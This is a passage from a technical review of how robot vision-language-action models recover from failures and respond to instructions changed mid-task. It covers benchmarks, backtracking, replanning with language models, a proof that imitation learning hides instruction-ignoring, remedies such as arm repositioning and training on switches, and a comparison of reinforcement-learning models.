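Giving the models images from earlier in the run also raised average recovery, from 23% to 27% for OpenVLA-OFT and from 18% to 19% for GR00T N1.5. Presumably the models could compare the current scene with the one before the failure.

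The obvious remedy is to train the models on recoveries. Four people steered the simulated robot out of 413 failure situations and recorded 3,184 demonstrations. These demonstrations supplied about 40% of the images in the new training mix. The test excluded the situations used for training.

| Model | Recovery before | Recovery after | Standard tasks before | Standard tasks after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
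| GR00T N1.5 | 17.8% | 21.2% | 86.5% | 87.2% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 23.0% | 25.4% | 97.1% | 96.6% |

The recovery gains are modest for so much data. (The paper's text puts OpenVLA-OFT's starting value at 20.8%, but its results for the four groups average 23.0%.) The training also had almost no effect on the standard tasks, where a robot has to recover from its own mistakes. OpenVLA-OFT had little room to improve there, but GR00T N1.5 still failed 13.5% of the time and gained only 0.7 points. Liu and colleagues suggest that knowing how to act from a failed state may not be enough, because the robot must also recognise the failure as it happens.

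### How much can a plain retry achieve?

A robot can sometimes recover without identifying what went wrong. Landeg and Tambe (2026), in *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack*, tested this with three VLAs without changing their weights. They added a small network that uses a VLA's internal signals to estimate the probability that the current attempt will fail. The network adds less than 1% to the VLA's size, and they trained it on the VLA's own attempts, labelled only as successes or failures.

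When the estimate passes a threshold, a controller pauses the VLA and moves the arm back along the path it just took. The controller also reverses the gripper's commands, so the gripper reopens if the arm backs up past a grasp. Then the same VLA tries again. The controller doesn't put any objects back, and the VLA receives no information about the failure.

The table shows the results on LIBERO-Long, a set of ten simulated tasks with several steps each. Every success rate comes from 2,500 attempts.

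| Model | Without backtracking | With backtracking | Reduction in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 61.0% | 68.4% | 19% |
| π0-FAST | 85.3% | 92.4% | 48% |
| π0.5 | 94.7% | 96.3% | 30% |

Both versions had the same time limit, and backing up counted against it, so extra time doesn't explain the gain. The benefit for π0.5 is the least certain. Landeg and Tambe chose their settings using part of the test data, and on the rest the gain was only 0.7 points instead of 1.6.

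Backtracking can also interrupt an attempt that would have succeeded. Let *F* and *S* be the shares of attempts that fail and succeed without backtracking. If it rescues a fraction *c* of the failures and spoils a fraction *b* of the successes:

change in success rate = *cF* − *bS*

On a set of shorter tasks, π0.5 already succeeded 99.2% of the time. Rescuing every failure would add 0.8 percentage points, but turning 1% of the successes into failures would remove almost 1 point. Backtracking is therefore most useful for a robot that fails often. On the shorter tasks, backtracking's effect ranged from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 5.1. With a lower threshold and longer retreats, it reduced π0.5's success rate by 1.9 points even on LIBERO-Long.

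The second attempt may succeed because the arm returns to a slightly different position, because the objects have moved, or because the VLA happens to output different actions. Landeg and Tambe couldn't separate these causes, but none of them involves a new strategy. Backing up and trying again is therefore a useful baseline, and researchers should check whether it would have worked as well before concluding that a robot understood its mistake.

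Backtracking may have done so much better than LIBERO-Recover would suggest partly because the controller stepped in early. On average, it first intervened after 11% to 22% of the time limit, often perhaps before the robot had disturbed much, whereas in LIBERO-Recover the robot starts after the damage is done.

### When a language model rewrites the program

In *VLCP* (Naouali, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a language model changes the robot's controller during an attempt. The model writes a short Python program that moves the arm for 50 control steps. It then receives new camera images, the old program and a record of what the robot did, and writes the next program. A full attempt lasts 500 steps, so the model writes about ten programs.

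The test consisted of 57 simulated tasks, each run once. The robot completed 20 of them with rewriting and 2 with a single program for the whole task. The simulator supplied the positions of the objects, so the robot didn't have to find them in the images.

This gap reflects more than recovery, because a model that writes ten programs can also handle the task one phase at a time, as its prompt encourages, while a single program has to cover everything. Naouali and colleagues therefore counted recoveries directly in a larger set of 75 pick-and-place attempts. In 55 of these, the robot closed its gripper at the object but failed to lift it. It later lifted the object in 15 of the 55 (27.3%), typically three programs after the miss. They counted the lift as a recovery even if the robot then failed to finish the task.

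Some of these recoveries look like informed corrections. After the robot missed a box of chocolate pudding in one attempt, the next program included the explanation that "the previous block closed before the hand got low enough" and lowered the hand further before closing the gripper. But the robot wasn't compared with one that varied its grasp at random, so the 27.3% may include some lucky retries.

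The robot also has to wait. Each rewrite took a median of 18.8 seconds, which adds up to about three minutes per attempt.

### Does the diagnosis help?

*Body-Grounded Replanning for Physically Adaptive Manipulation* (Saito and Kera, 2026) included the comparison that Naouali's group lacked. The robot must reach a target while one joint has a limited range or its arm carries an extra weight. If a joint works too hard or nears its limit, progress stalls, or the arm touches something too early, a language model receives the joint measurements and the strategies already tried. It then chooses from nine options, such as approaching from the left or from above, backing off, or carrying on.

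One alternative replaced the language model with fixed rules for each kind of problem. Another did not use the joint measurements and tried a fixed list of strategies in order. Each method had 80 trials on a physical arm.

| Method | Success | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with joint measurements | 96.3% | 24.6 s |
| Fixed list of strategies | 96.3% | 28.2 s |
| Rules for each kind of problem | 66.3% | 35.4 s |

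The language model found a working strategy sooner, but trying the options in a fixed order succeeded just as often. The times exclude the pauses while the language model ran, so its real speed advantage may be smaller or nonexistent.

In simulation, each method had 1,000 attempts. A robot that never changed its strategy succeeded 96.9% of the time, and one that used the language model succeeded 96.7% of the time, so most of these conditions didn't require a change of strategy. The clearest exception was a restriction on the second joint, where the robot succeeded 78% of the time when it kept its first strategy, 92% with the language model and 93% with the fixed list. The language model's diagnosis reduced the average load on the joints by about 6%, but the experiments don't show that it was necessary for success.

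A fixed list of options works when the list is short and a wrong choice does no harm. A robot with nine ways to reach a target can reasonably guess. But in the wine-bottle case from LIBERO-Recover, each wrong guess pushed the bowl around and made the next attempt harder.

### Learning a rule for blocked moves

The prompts and code around a language model also affect how it recovers. *EMHO* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) keeps a model's weights fixed and improves this *harness*, which controls the model's planning, memory and tools. The model first attempts a set of simulated tasks. A second model then reads the records, looks for recurring mistakes and edits the harness. The new version replaces the old one only if the model completes more of the tasks with it. The researchers ran ten rounds of this process.

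One of the model's recurring mistakes was to repeat a blocked move. The simulator reports failed moves without giving a reason. The edited harness records the failure, cancels the remaining moves in the plan, and prompts the model to make a new plan from the latest image without trying the same direction again. With this harness, the model also estimates distances from the image after almost every blocked move, up from about 70%. The share of next moves that the simulator could carry out rose from about 44% to 68%.

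The robots with the edited harness were also more likely to keep getting closer to their target after a block, which matters because a move can be possible but useless. On navigation tasks that the second model hadn't used for its edits, the larger of two models improved from 66.0% to 75.3%, and the smaller from 48.7% to 56.7%. These figures are somewhat optimistic because Lee and colleagues report the best score from all the rounds rather than the score of a version chosen in advance.

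After a block, the robot changes its behaviour using a rule drawn from earlier attempts, which can be wrong for a new situation. One version of the rule made the robot step sideways after a blocked or repeated approach. This helped on simple navigation tasks, but on a long one it kept sending the robot into nearby obstacles. Lee and colleagues' extended method, EMHO-Merge, compares the attempts a rule improved with those it made worse. In this case, it limited the sideways step to situations with evidence that something was in the way.

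Failures without an error message were harder to fix. When the robot could carry out every action but made no progress, it had to detect from its own history that it was stuck. In object-handling tasks, the edits reduced nearly identical new plans only from about 21% to 18%, and repeated grasps at the same spot only from about 30% to 26%.

### Recovery on a physical robot

*Addressing the Orchestration Gap in Generalist Robots via Physical Agency* (Galanti, Shah and Dao, 2026) reports the best results on a physical robot. Its system, Pigey, uses a language model to direct two existing tools: π0.5, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, and a program that plans grasps and arm movements geometrically. The experiments used both tools without retraining them.

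After each grasp, a sensor measures how far the gripper has closed, and the language model checks an image from the wrist camera. If the sensor indicates an empty gripper, the system counts the grasp as failed even if the tool reported success. The robot looks again and retries once. After a second failure, the language model switches to the other tool. The robot must confirm that it is holding an object before placing it, which should prevent it from carrying an empty gripper to the plate.

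In four tasks, the experimenters interfered while the robot worked. They compared Pigey with π0.5 alone and with TiPToP, a system that plans a whole pick-and-place movement and executes it without checking. Each method had five trials per task.

| Disturbance | π0.5 alone | TiPToP | Pigey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll of tape moved as the robot reaches for it | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Container removed as the robot touches it | 0 | 0 | 4 |
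| Object dropped onto the empty plate meant for a doll | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Bowl moved after the robot has released the doll | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Pigey succeeded in 18 of 20 trials, and π0.5 alone succeeded in 2. That difference is much too large to be chance, but it doesn't measure recovery alone. In the full set of 30 tasks, π0.5 most often failed by going for the wrong object, so it may have failed some of these trials before recovery mattered. The tape task is the fairest comparison because the tape was the only object, but five trials per method are too few to measure the difference well. Pigey also had a second tool to fall back on, which π0.5 alone did not.

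The four recoveries required different things. When the tape moved, the robot had to find it and plan a new grasp. When the plate was no longer empty, the robot put the doll in a bowl instead. The instruction had already told it to use an empty bowl if there was no empty plate, so it only had to notice the change.

Another set of tasks is closer to level 4 of LIBERO-Recover. In one, the robot had to put the doll in a cup that already contained a computer mouse, and in another, the doll was hidden under a container. Pigey succeeded in all five trials of each, and in 18 of 20 trials across the four obstacle tasks, while the other two methods never succeeded. Pigey added a step that the instruction didn't mention, which retrying the same step can't do. Its designers had given it general guidance for this. Their recovery rules include emptying a destination that holds the wrong things, and the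 prompt describes how to search under other objects.

The full cup resembles the full cabinet, except that Pigey took out the mouse without asking, and the experimenters counted that as success.

These results come from a single arm at a table. In a simulated benchmark that changes the objects, positions and goals of familiar tasks, a version of Pigey with different grasping tools raised average success from 12.8% to 53.3%. On the physical robot, Pigey failed 4 of 150 trials across all 30 tasks. Two of these were failed grasps. In the other two, the system misclassified the failure as a success, so it did not start a recovery.

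## What happens when a person changes the instruction while the robot is acting?

When a person says "put the mug in the sink instead", the robot can respond only if its policy uses the words to choose its movements. The new instruction doesn't change the robot's next camera image, as dropping the mug would. The easiest case to test is an instruction that changes before the robot has moved.

### Instructions changed before the start

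In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) changed seven aspects of the simulated LIBERO tasks, including the camera angle, the lighting and the wording of the instruction. Rewording the instruction lowered the success rate by an average of 25 percentage points, the second smallest drop of the seven. The drop may have been smaller than most because the models interpreted the new wording correctly or because instructions had little effect on their actions, however they were worded.

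To find out which, the group first left the instruction blank. OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on the tasks that vary the object, and its success fell sharply only on the long tasks. The group then replaced the goal, for example by telling the robot to pick up the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup when both were in the scene. Success dropped almost to zero, and the robots tended to carry out the original task.

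Models differ in how much they ignore the instruction. *Stable Language Guidance for Vision–Language–Action Models* (Zhan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also tested blank instructions, which lowered the success rate from 94% to 25% for π0 and from 95% to 50% for π0.5. Both models therefore used the instruction, but π0.5 still succeeded half the time without one.

*LIBERO-PRO* (2025), another modified version of the benchmark, concludes that scores above 90% on the original tasks largely reflect memorised movements. It changes the objects' appearance, their positions, the wording, the task or the surroundings, one at a time, and averages the results into a total score. Singh and Kanjilal (2026), in *RageVLA*, criticise this score because it hides complete failures. OpenVLA's total is 0.52 out of 1, but it scored 0.00 on every test that moved the objects or changed the task. It averaged 0.95 when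 only the objects' appearance or the wording changed, since a memorised movement still works then.

The zeros on changed tasks may be misleading. Singh and Kanjilal found that the benchmark's software takes the instruction from a file name, which stays the same when the task changes. Many test programs therefore give the robot the old instruction but score it on the new task. Singh and Kanjilal couldn't determine which published scores this affects. They cite an independent test, reported in an online discussion of the benchmark's code, in which π0.5 received the new instruction. It scored 0.26, compared with 0.01 on the official leaderboard. So π0.5 still failed about three times out of four, but it sometimes followed the new instruction.

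### A deadline before the grasp

In *Escaping the instruction black hole of vision-language-action policies via optimal-transport wormholes*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) told π0.5 to put the alphabet soup in a basket, then changed the instruction to the salad dressing while the arm was reaching for the soup. When the change came at step 8, the robot followed the new instruction in 7 of 10 trials. When it came at step 16 (0.4 seconds later, at 20 steps per second), the robot followed it in 1 of 10 trials and still put the soup in the basket in 7.

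Li and colleagues' main test used two identical bowls, one on a stove and one on a cabinet. The robot had to put one of them on a plate, and at the start only the instruction determined which. When the instruction switched to the other bowl at the start, π0 and π0.5 fetched the newly named bowl in 80 of 80 trials. When it switched 15 steps later, they did so in 2 of 80. Success had already fallen to half or less for a switch at step 10, which was 30 to 40 steps before the gripper normally closed on the bowl. The robot therefore stopped responding one and a half to two seconds before it touched anything, while it could still easily have changed direction.

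The group then ran 160 trials per model in which the instruction changed after this deadline but before the grasp. π0.5 fetched the new bowl in two trials. It completed the old task in 72% of trials and stalled without completing either task in 27%. π0 never fetched the new bowl. It completed the old task in about half of its trials and stalled in the rest.

How late a person can change the instruction and still have the robot follow it depends on what they change. In ten kitchen tasks, Li and colleagues compared switching to a different object with keeping the same bowl but changing where it should go. The table shows how often π0.5 followed the new instruction.

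| Step of the switch | Different object | Same object, new destination |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48 of 48 | 16 of 16 |
| 20 | 12 of 48 | 16 of 16 |
| 40 | 7 of 48 | 16 of 16 |
| 60 | 1 of 48 | 14 of 16 |

The robot reaches for the bowl in the same way whether the bowl will go on the stove or on the plate, so the destination can be changed for longer. Success with new destinations collapsed only at step 80, when the arm was already carrying the bowl towards the old one. "Put it in the sink instead" also changes the destination, so a robot like π0.5 would probably obey it while reaching for the mug, but not once it was well on its way to the cabinet.

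Li and colleagues also measured how much a new instruction changed the policy's next movement:

ρ = (Δ · *d*) / |*d*|²

Here *d* is the change in movement that the new task requires, and Δ is the change that the new instruction actually produces. If the arm should move 10 cm further to the left but the new instruction shifts it by only 1 cm, ρ is 0.1. For π0.5, ρ was 0.93 at the start, 0.42 at step 10 and 0.01 at step 20. Over the same period, the network's attention to the instruction (the weight it places on that part of its input) stayed at or above 92% of its starting level, so the instruction still entered the computation even when it hardly affected the movement. For π0, ρ stayed between 0.36 and 0.49 during the approach and grasp, but this partial response was not enough for the robot to ever fetch the new bowl.

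The group also trained a simple classifier to predict the task from the model's image features, computed without any instruction. At the start, the classifier did no better than chance because the two scenes were identical. At step 10, it was right 100% of the time for π0.5 and 96% for π0. The robot stopped responding to new instructions at about the time its camera images showed which task it was doing.

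Other groups have found the same decline in other models. *Causeway* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) swapped the instruction at different points of a movement in π0.5, OpenVLA-OFT and GR00T N1.5. In all three, the swap's effect on the next movement shrank by a factor of 10 to 100 before the gripper reached the object. *DERAIL* (2026) adds two models that learn to predict how the scene will develop as well as how to act. One of them, LingBot-VA, followed 94% of switches at step 10 and 59% at step 25 on the kitchen tasks. On a separate set of tasks with coloured blocks and a button, it followed none of the switches made at the latest point tested.

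### Why the training loss doesn't reveal the problem

Li and colleagues prove that ordinary imitation learning can't detect this failure. In the usual demonstrations, a person carries out one instruction from start to finish. Let *s* be everything the policy receives apart from the instruction: the images, the arm's position and its recent motion. Let *l* be the instruction and *A* the demonstrator's next actions. Training minimises the average error of the policy π over the demonstrations:

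*J*(π) = E[error(π(*s*, *l*), *A*)]

Some states occur in the demonstrations with only one instruction. For example, a gripper just above the soup may occur only with the instruction to fetch the soup. Call such states *committed*, and let *g*(*s*) be the one instruction that goes with state *s*. Now take any policy π and build a second policy, π′, that ignores the instruction in committed states:

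π′(*s*, *l*) = π(*s*, *g*(*s*)) if *s* is committed, and π(*s*, *l*) otherwise

In the training data, the instruction in a committed state is always *g*(*s*), so the two policies give the same output for every training example and *J*(π′) = *J*(π). But if a person changes the instruction in a committed state, π′ still outputs the action for the old one.

The same point can be put in terms of information. Let *H*(*L* | *s*) be the uncertainty that remains about the instruction once the state is known, and *I*(*A*; *L* | *s*) the information that the instruction adds about the action. The added information can't exceed the remaining uncertainty, which is zero in a committed state:

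*I*(*A*; *L* | *s*) ≤ *H*(*L* | *s*) = 0

More demonstrations of the same kind therefore won't solve the problem. A thousand more uninterrupted recordings of people fetching soup would still pair the gripper above the soup with a single instruction. The training data needs to pair the same state with different instructions, so that a policy that ignores the words makes errors. For the same reason, a policy can score perfectly on ordinary tests while ignoring its instruction for most of every task.

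The argument also covers instructions changed before the start. If a scene appears in training with only one task, the first image already reveals the task, and every state is committed. To break such links, Singh and Kanjilal generated new demonstrations in which the objects stood in random places and tasks moved to other scenes. Their model scored 0.52 on LIBERO-PRO's changed tasks, twice π0.5's score in the independent test. Most of that advantage came from one of the four task groups. They also gave their model a list of the objects' positions, so the new data may not explain the whole advantage.

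The proof doesn't show that training will produce a policy that ignores new instructions, because a policy that responds to them has the same loss. Something other than the loss has to favour one over the other. As evidence that training favours the policy that ignores them, Li and colleagues cite their own experiments and earlier research in which neural networks tended to rely on the simplest sufficient cue. The proof also assumes that a committed state identifies the instruction with certainty. In real recordings, the same arm position will sometimes occur in two tasks, and ignoring the instruction then slightly reduces accuracy. The response to new instructions should therefore weaken gradually rather than stop at a sharp boundary.

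### Strengthening the new instruction

An obvious remedy is to give the new instruction more influence. Li and colleagues tried several ways of doing this in the two-bowl task and compared them with moving the arm and with retraining the model. The table shows how often the robot fetched the new bowl when the instruction changed between the deadline and the grasp.

| Remedy | π0.5 | π0 |
|---|---|---|
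| None | 1.2% | 0% |
| Strengthen the new instruction (best version) | 11.2% | Not tested |
| Return the arm to its starting position, then restart | 90.0% | 83.8% |
| Move the arm to a state from the new task | 93.1% | 93.1% |
| Train on recorded switches | 85.2% | 62.5% |
| Train on recorded switches, with a separate channel for the instruction | 92.1% | 55.9% |

Discarding the actions left over from the old instruction raised success only to 3.8%, so the robot wasn't just finishing an action chunk. Increasing the network's attention to the new words gave at most 5% success. The best method compared the movements the policy produced for the old and new instructions and exaggerated the difference. It worked in 8 or 9 of 20 trials just after the deadline, but in at most 1 of 20 at any later step.

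*DERAIL* gets more out of the same idea. Its method looks for other tasks whose usual path passes close to the arm's current position, since these are the ones most likely to draw the robot off course. It then corrects the action:

*a* = *a*ₙ + Σ *w*ᵢ(*a*ₙ − *a*ᵢ)

Here *a*ₙ is the policy's action for the new instruction, *a*ᵢ is its action for interfering task *i*, and the weight *w*ᵢ increases as the arm gets closer to that task's usual path. Suppose the robot is reaching for a red block when the person asks for the blue one, which is to the right. The policy moves the arm 3 cm forward for "red", and 3 cm forward and 1 cm to the right for "blue". With a weight of 0.6, the corrected action is 3 cm forward and 1.6 cm to the right.

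In the simulation with coloured blocks and a button, the correction raised π0.5's success rate from 6% to 55% when the instruction changed about halfway through the approach, but only from 1% to 14% for the latest changes. On a physical arm that had to switch from one block to another, π0 succeeded in 52 of 80 trials with the correction and 22 of 80 without it.

These results don't contradict the low figure for the two bowls, because the tasks and the trained models were different. In both studies, the method did worse when the switch came later. The method exaggerates the difference between the movements that the two instructions would produce at the time of the switch. If the policy would move straight towards the red block in either case, that difference is zero and the method has no effect.

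### Moving the arm first

If the policy's movements depend on where the arm is rather than on the instruction, the robot can switch tasks by moving its arm. Li and colleagues' method, Wormhole, stores the positions the arm passed through on its way to the object in earlier successful runs of each task. When the instruction changes, a separate program opens the gripper, lifts the arm, moves it to a suitable stored position for the new task and lowers it. The unchanged policy then takes over. Because the training data pairs the arm's state with the new task, the policy should complete that task whether or not it uses the instruction.

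This worked in 149 of 160 trials for each model. Across all the remedies the group tried without retraining, success depended mainly on where the arm was when the policy took over. π0.5 succeeded 88% of the time when the arm was within 3 cm of the new task's usual approach, but only 3% of the time when it was more than 15 cm away. Wormhole chooses the position using a mathematical technique called optimal transport, but a simple weighted average gave practically the same position in these scenes.

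Returning the arm to its starting position works for a different reason. Many tasks start there, so the policy still needs the instruction and responds to it. This method took about as long overall as Wormhole and was nearly as reliable for π0.5, though the arm changed direction more abruptly. On the kitchen tasks, it worked better for early switches to a different object. With a switch at step 20, π0.5 succeeded in 98% of trials after returning to the start and 71% with Wormhole, but with a switch at step 40 the two methods were about equal. Returning to the start is also simpler and needs no recordings of the new task.

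Both methods make the robot drop whatever it is holding. This causes no problems in the simulation, but a real robot carrying a full mug would have to put it down before following the new instruction.

Wang and colleagues' method, Causeway, also brings the arm to a position from the new task, but the VLA itself produces the movement. At every step, Causeway calculates a small change to the network's internal values that would turn its output towards that position, and applies it without altering the trained weights. The group tested Causeway on 71 pairs of kitchen tasks with different objects, switching the instruction at step 30, at step 60 or after the first task was complete.

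| Model | Instruction switched, no help | With Causeway |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 26.0% | 61.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 3.4% | 64.5% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 9.9% | 47.5% |

All three models almost always succeeded at the same tasks from the normal start. For OpenVLA-OFT, the group also tried moving the arm into position with an ordinary controller, which led to 47% success with a direct movement and 74% with a hand-designed path that turned the wrist first. Causeway therefore has the advantage that nobody has to design such a path, but it is not the most reliable way to get the arm into position.

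Wang and colleagues switched the instruction just before the grasp in 35 trials on a physical arm running π0.5. The robot succeeded 14% of the time without Causeway and 94% with it. If the robot already held the right object, Causeway could redirect it without making it put the object down. In one sequence, the robot was carrying a bowl to a plate and took it to a shelf instead.

### Training on switches

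Moving the arm gets the new task done but doesn't make the policy more responsive. To improve the policy itself, Li and colleagues generated the kind of data that, according to their proof, it needs. In simulation, a script interrupted π0.5 after the instruction changed, moved the arm above the new bowl or part of the way there, and let the model finish. They then trained π0.5 on about 590 successful episodes. Without the script's help, the retrained model fetched the new bowl in 85% of trials, up from 1%.

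One version, which let the instruction affect the movements only through a channel trained to locate the named object, reached 92%. When applied to π0, the same design did worse than plain training. All of this training used the same pair of bowls as the test, with different starting positions, so the results don't show that a model trained this way would respond to switches between other tasks.

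Recording switches between every pair of tasks would take far too long, because 100 tasks have 9,900 ordered pairs. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *SwitchVLA*, avoid this by reusing ordinary demonstrations. During training, they pair each moment of a demonstration with the correct instruction or with one for another task. The target movement depends on which it is and on whether the gripper is touching something:

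- If the instruction matches, the robot continues as in the demonstration (*forward*).
- If the instruction doesn't match and the gripper is touching the object, the robot reverses its recent movements, for example to put the object back (*rollback*).
- If the instruction doesn't match and there is no contact, the robot moves to the usual starting position for the new task (*advance*).

The same state now appears with several instructions that require different movements, so a policy that ignores the instruction has a higher training loss. The model also receives the previous instruction, which indicates what it was doing before the switch.

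The table compares SwitchVLA with π0. "Early" means before contact, "middle" during contact and "late" after the first task.

| Test | Model | No switch | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | π0 | 92% | 41% | 8% | 10% |
| Simulation | SwitchVLA | 93% | 94% | 51% | 69% |
| Physical robot 1 | π0 | 98% | 50% | 0% | 32% |
| Physical robot 1 | SwitchVLA | 96% | 99% | 95% | 75% |
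| Physical robot 2 | π0 | 100% | 75% | 0% | 65% |
| Physical robot 2 | SwitchVLA | 100% | 95% | 97% | 94% |

A trial counted as a success only if the robot also dealt properly with the old task. A robot that dropped the first object and then completed the new task would have failed, which may partly explain π0's zeros. The physical tests also used the group's own version of π0. But the difference was still large for early switches, when the robot had nothing to put back.

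Reversing a movement undoes only some actions. A robot can put back a box of biscuits by reversing its last few seconds of movement, but it can't get poured water back into its container that way. Li, Zhao and colleagues also acknowledge that contact is only a rough measure of how far a task has progressed.

A model can also generate its own training data, because each successful switch made with *DERAIL*'s corrections can be recorded as an example of leaving one task for another. Training π0.5 on these recordings raised its success rate with early switches on the block and button tasks from 23% to 57%, without any corrections during the test. Training it on the same number of its own successes achieved without corrections raised the rate only to 33%.

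### Stopping or redirecting a robot

A person who says "stop" needs the robot to obey wherever its arm is. *DERAIL* describes two tests using the instruction "remain still". In the first, the researchers gave that instruction in place of the normal one, and several models still made recognisable attempts at the task and sometimes completed it. The words may have been unfamiliar to the models, so in the second test the researchers trained a policy on the instruction and then switched to it while the robot was moving. The robot often failed to stop, and if the gripper was already close to an object, the arm tended to keep going and grasp it.

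The proof explains how this could happen. If none of the examples of staying motionless show an arm about to grasp something, an arm in that position still appears with only one kind of movement. Li and colleagues suggest that a policy could ignore other inputs in the same way, including a user's preferences and safety constraints, once the state is enough to predict the demonstrator's next action.

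A stop command therefore shouldn't depend on the policy. A button, or a separate program that recognises the command and blocks the policy's output, works whatever the policy has learned, but it only halts the arm. If the person then gives a new instruction and the policy resumes from the same position, the robot may well go back to the old task. On present evidence, it's safer for the robot to put down what it's holding and return to its starting position before beginning the new task.

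A high-level planner doesn't solve this on its own. Even if the planner reacts at once, as in Hi Robot, it passes its new command to the VLA as another sentence. The planner may correctly tell the VLA to put the mug in the sink while the arm carries on towards the cabinet.

Li, Zhao and colleagues note that many systems with a planner finish the current task before starting the next. Such a system would put the mug in the cabinet first, and might still fail at the next task. When Wang and colleagues switched the instruction after the first task was complete, π0.5 succeeded 25% of the time without help, and the other two models succeeded less than 4% of the time. The arm had ended the first task in a position from which the model couldn't begin the second.

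A planner can help if it can move the arm without the VLA, as Pigey can. It could detect that the arm is still heading for the cabinet, stop the VLA, move the arm back and only then give the VLA the new instruction.

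## What must a system have learned in order to adapt?

Following a new instruction and getting round a shut door are both ways for a robot to adapt, but they may use different knowledge. To follow the instruction, the robot has to connect a different outcome with the movements that lead to it, while to get round the door it has to register that a familiar movement no longer leads where it used to. Theories of learning distinguish the two by what the learner has stored.

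### Three kinds of learner

A *model-free* learner stores the value of each action, meaning the total reward it can expect after taking that action. It keeps no record of where the reward comes from. A *model-based* learner stores what each action does and how much reward each place holds, and it computes the values when it has to choose. This stored knowledge is a *world model*, which the learner uses to predict what each action will lead to.

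The *successor representation* lies between these. A learner of this kind, called a successor learner below, stores which places usually follow and values those places separately. Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, compare all three. In simplified form, a successor learner computes a value like this:

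V(*s*) = Σ M(*s*, *s*′) R(*s*′)

The sum runs over all places *s*′. R(*s*′) is the reward at *s*′, and M(*s*, *s*′) is the number of visits to *s*′ that the learner expects after *s*, with later visits counting for less.

Suppose a robot stands at a junction. One move takes it into the left or the right corridor, and a second move takes it to the far end. The left end holds a reward of 10 and the right end a reward of 5. With a discount of 0.9, a reward that comes one move later is worth 0.9 times as much. Going left is therefore worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, and going right 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. A model-free robot stores just these two numbers. A successor robot stores M = 0.9 for reaching the left end after moving left, and stores the reward there, R = 10, separately. All three kinds of robot go left.

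Now someone changes only the far end of the left corridor. They put the robot in that corridor, where it can discover the change, and then return it to the junction. The table shows the robot's next choice.

| Learner | What it has stored about going left | The left reward drops to 0 | A barrier blocks the left corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-free | It is worth 9 | Goes left | Goes left |
| Successor | The left end follows (0.9) and holds 10 | Goes right | Goes left |
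| Model-based | It leads to the corridor, which leads to the left end, which holds 10 | Goes right | Goes right |

The model-free robot goes left both times because it hasn't made that move from the junction since the change, so its stored value for the move is still 9. The successor robot can replace the 10 with a 0, which makes going left worth 0.9 × 0 = 0. The barrier is harder for this robot because it keeps a separate forecast for going left from the junction. That forecast still includes the end, even though the robot has learned that the corridor no longer leads there. Only the model-based robot combines the two steps and finds that going left no longer leads to the end.

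The other robots will learn eventually. If each wasted trip halves the error in the model-free robot's stored value for going left, that value falls from 9 to 4.5 after one trip and to 2.25 after two, and the robot then turns right. The first choice after the change distinguishes the learners.

The successor robot can also fail to adapt when its goal changes. Suppose the right corridor has a side room that the robot has never entered because it has always been empty. Now the room holds a reward of 20. Turning right and then entering the room would be worth 0.9 × 20 = 18, but the robot's forecast for going right includes no visits to the room, so the reward adds nothing to its estimate and it still goes left. Its forecasts describe what will happen if it keeps behaving as before, so they help when a familiar place changes in value, but not when the new goal requires behaviour the robot has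 never had a reason to try.

VLAs trained only by imitation are none of these kinds of learner, since their training includes no rewards, but the same distinction applies to the tests they are given. The instruction "Put it in the sink instead" changes which outcome counts as success, while a shut cabinet door changes the result of a movement. A robot may pass one kind of test and fail the other.

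### Mazes with new rewards and new barriers

The corridor example follows the logic of psychologist Edward Tolman's experiments with rats in mazes. Russek and colleagues simulated two of these experiments on a grid. In the *latent learning* task, the learner first explores the maze at random. It is then placed repeatedly at a spot that now holds a reward, without walking there. In the *detour* task, a barrier appears on the shortest route to a reward after the learner has practised that route. The learner experiences the barrier only from the square next to it. In both tasks, the learner then returns to the start, and the test is whether it takes the best route at once.

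The successor learner took the shortest path to the new reward, but in the detour task it would have walked up to the barrier. The model-free learner failed both tasks, even though Russek and colleagues let it look one step ahead. None of the wide range of settings they checked turned a failure into a success, so the failures come from what the learner stores rather than how quickly it learns.

They then tried two ways of improving the successor learner. One version also stores what each action does and recomputes its forecasts before every choice. It passed the detour task, but its forecasts were still based on how it had acted in the past, so when a larger reward appeared away from its usual route, it went for the smaller one. The other version stores single moves and replays them between choices. After replaying 10,000 of them, it passed all three tests.

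With enough replay, a learner that stores only action values also passed all three tests. A correct first choice therefore doesn't show whether the learner consulted a world model at that moment or had already updated its stored values. To tell these apart, an experimenter would have to limit the time for replay. Without enough replay, the action-value learner fails all three tests, while the successor learner can still respond to the new reward.

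### People handle changed rewards better than changed paths

People show a similar difference. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* (Giallanza, Campbell and Cohen, 2024) describes an experiment in which participants learned two sequences of three pictures, each ending in a reward. The experimenters then swapped either the rewards or the final pictures, and showed participants only the later part of each sequence. Participants adjusted their preference between the two starting pictures well above chance in both cases, but did slightly better when the rewards had changed.

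A larger experiment found a much sharper difference. In *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* (Musial, Hall-McMaster and colleagues, 2026), people searched virtual apartments for hidden cash, each with ten locations and four possible routes. They made 24 trips from the entrance, then nine short trips that began further in, where they could discover what had changed. Finally, they made five choices from the entrance again. The main test included 130 people with low-risk drinking habits, all of whom preferred the best route before the change.

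Participants' odds of switching to the new best route were about 1,190 times as high after a reward changed as after the connections between locations changed. (For comparison, raising a probability from 5% to 95% multiplies the odds by 361.) After the connections changed, participants were no more likely to switch than in a control condition where the best route stayed the same.

This looks like the successor learner, but one result doesn't fit. When a new reward appeared somewhere participants had rarely visited, they adapted about as well as to any other changed reward. A successor learner whose forecasts reflect its own habits should have failed, like the robot that ignores the side room. Musial and colleagues suggest that participants may instead have formed their forecasts from the first four trips, when the experimenters made them try every route, so their forecasts would include the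 rarely visited places.

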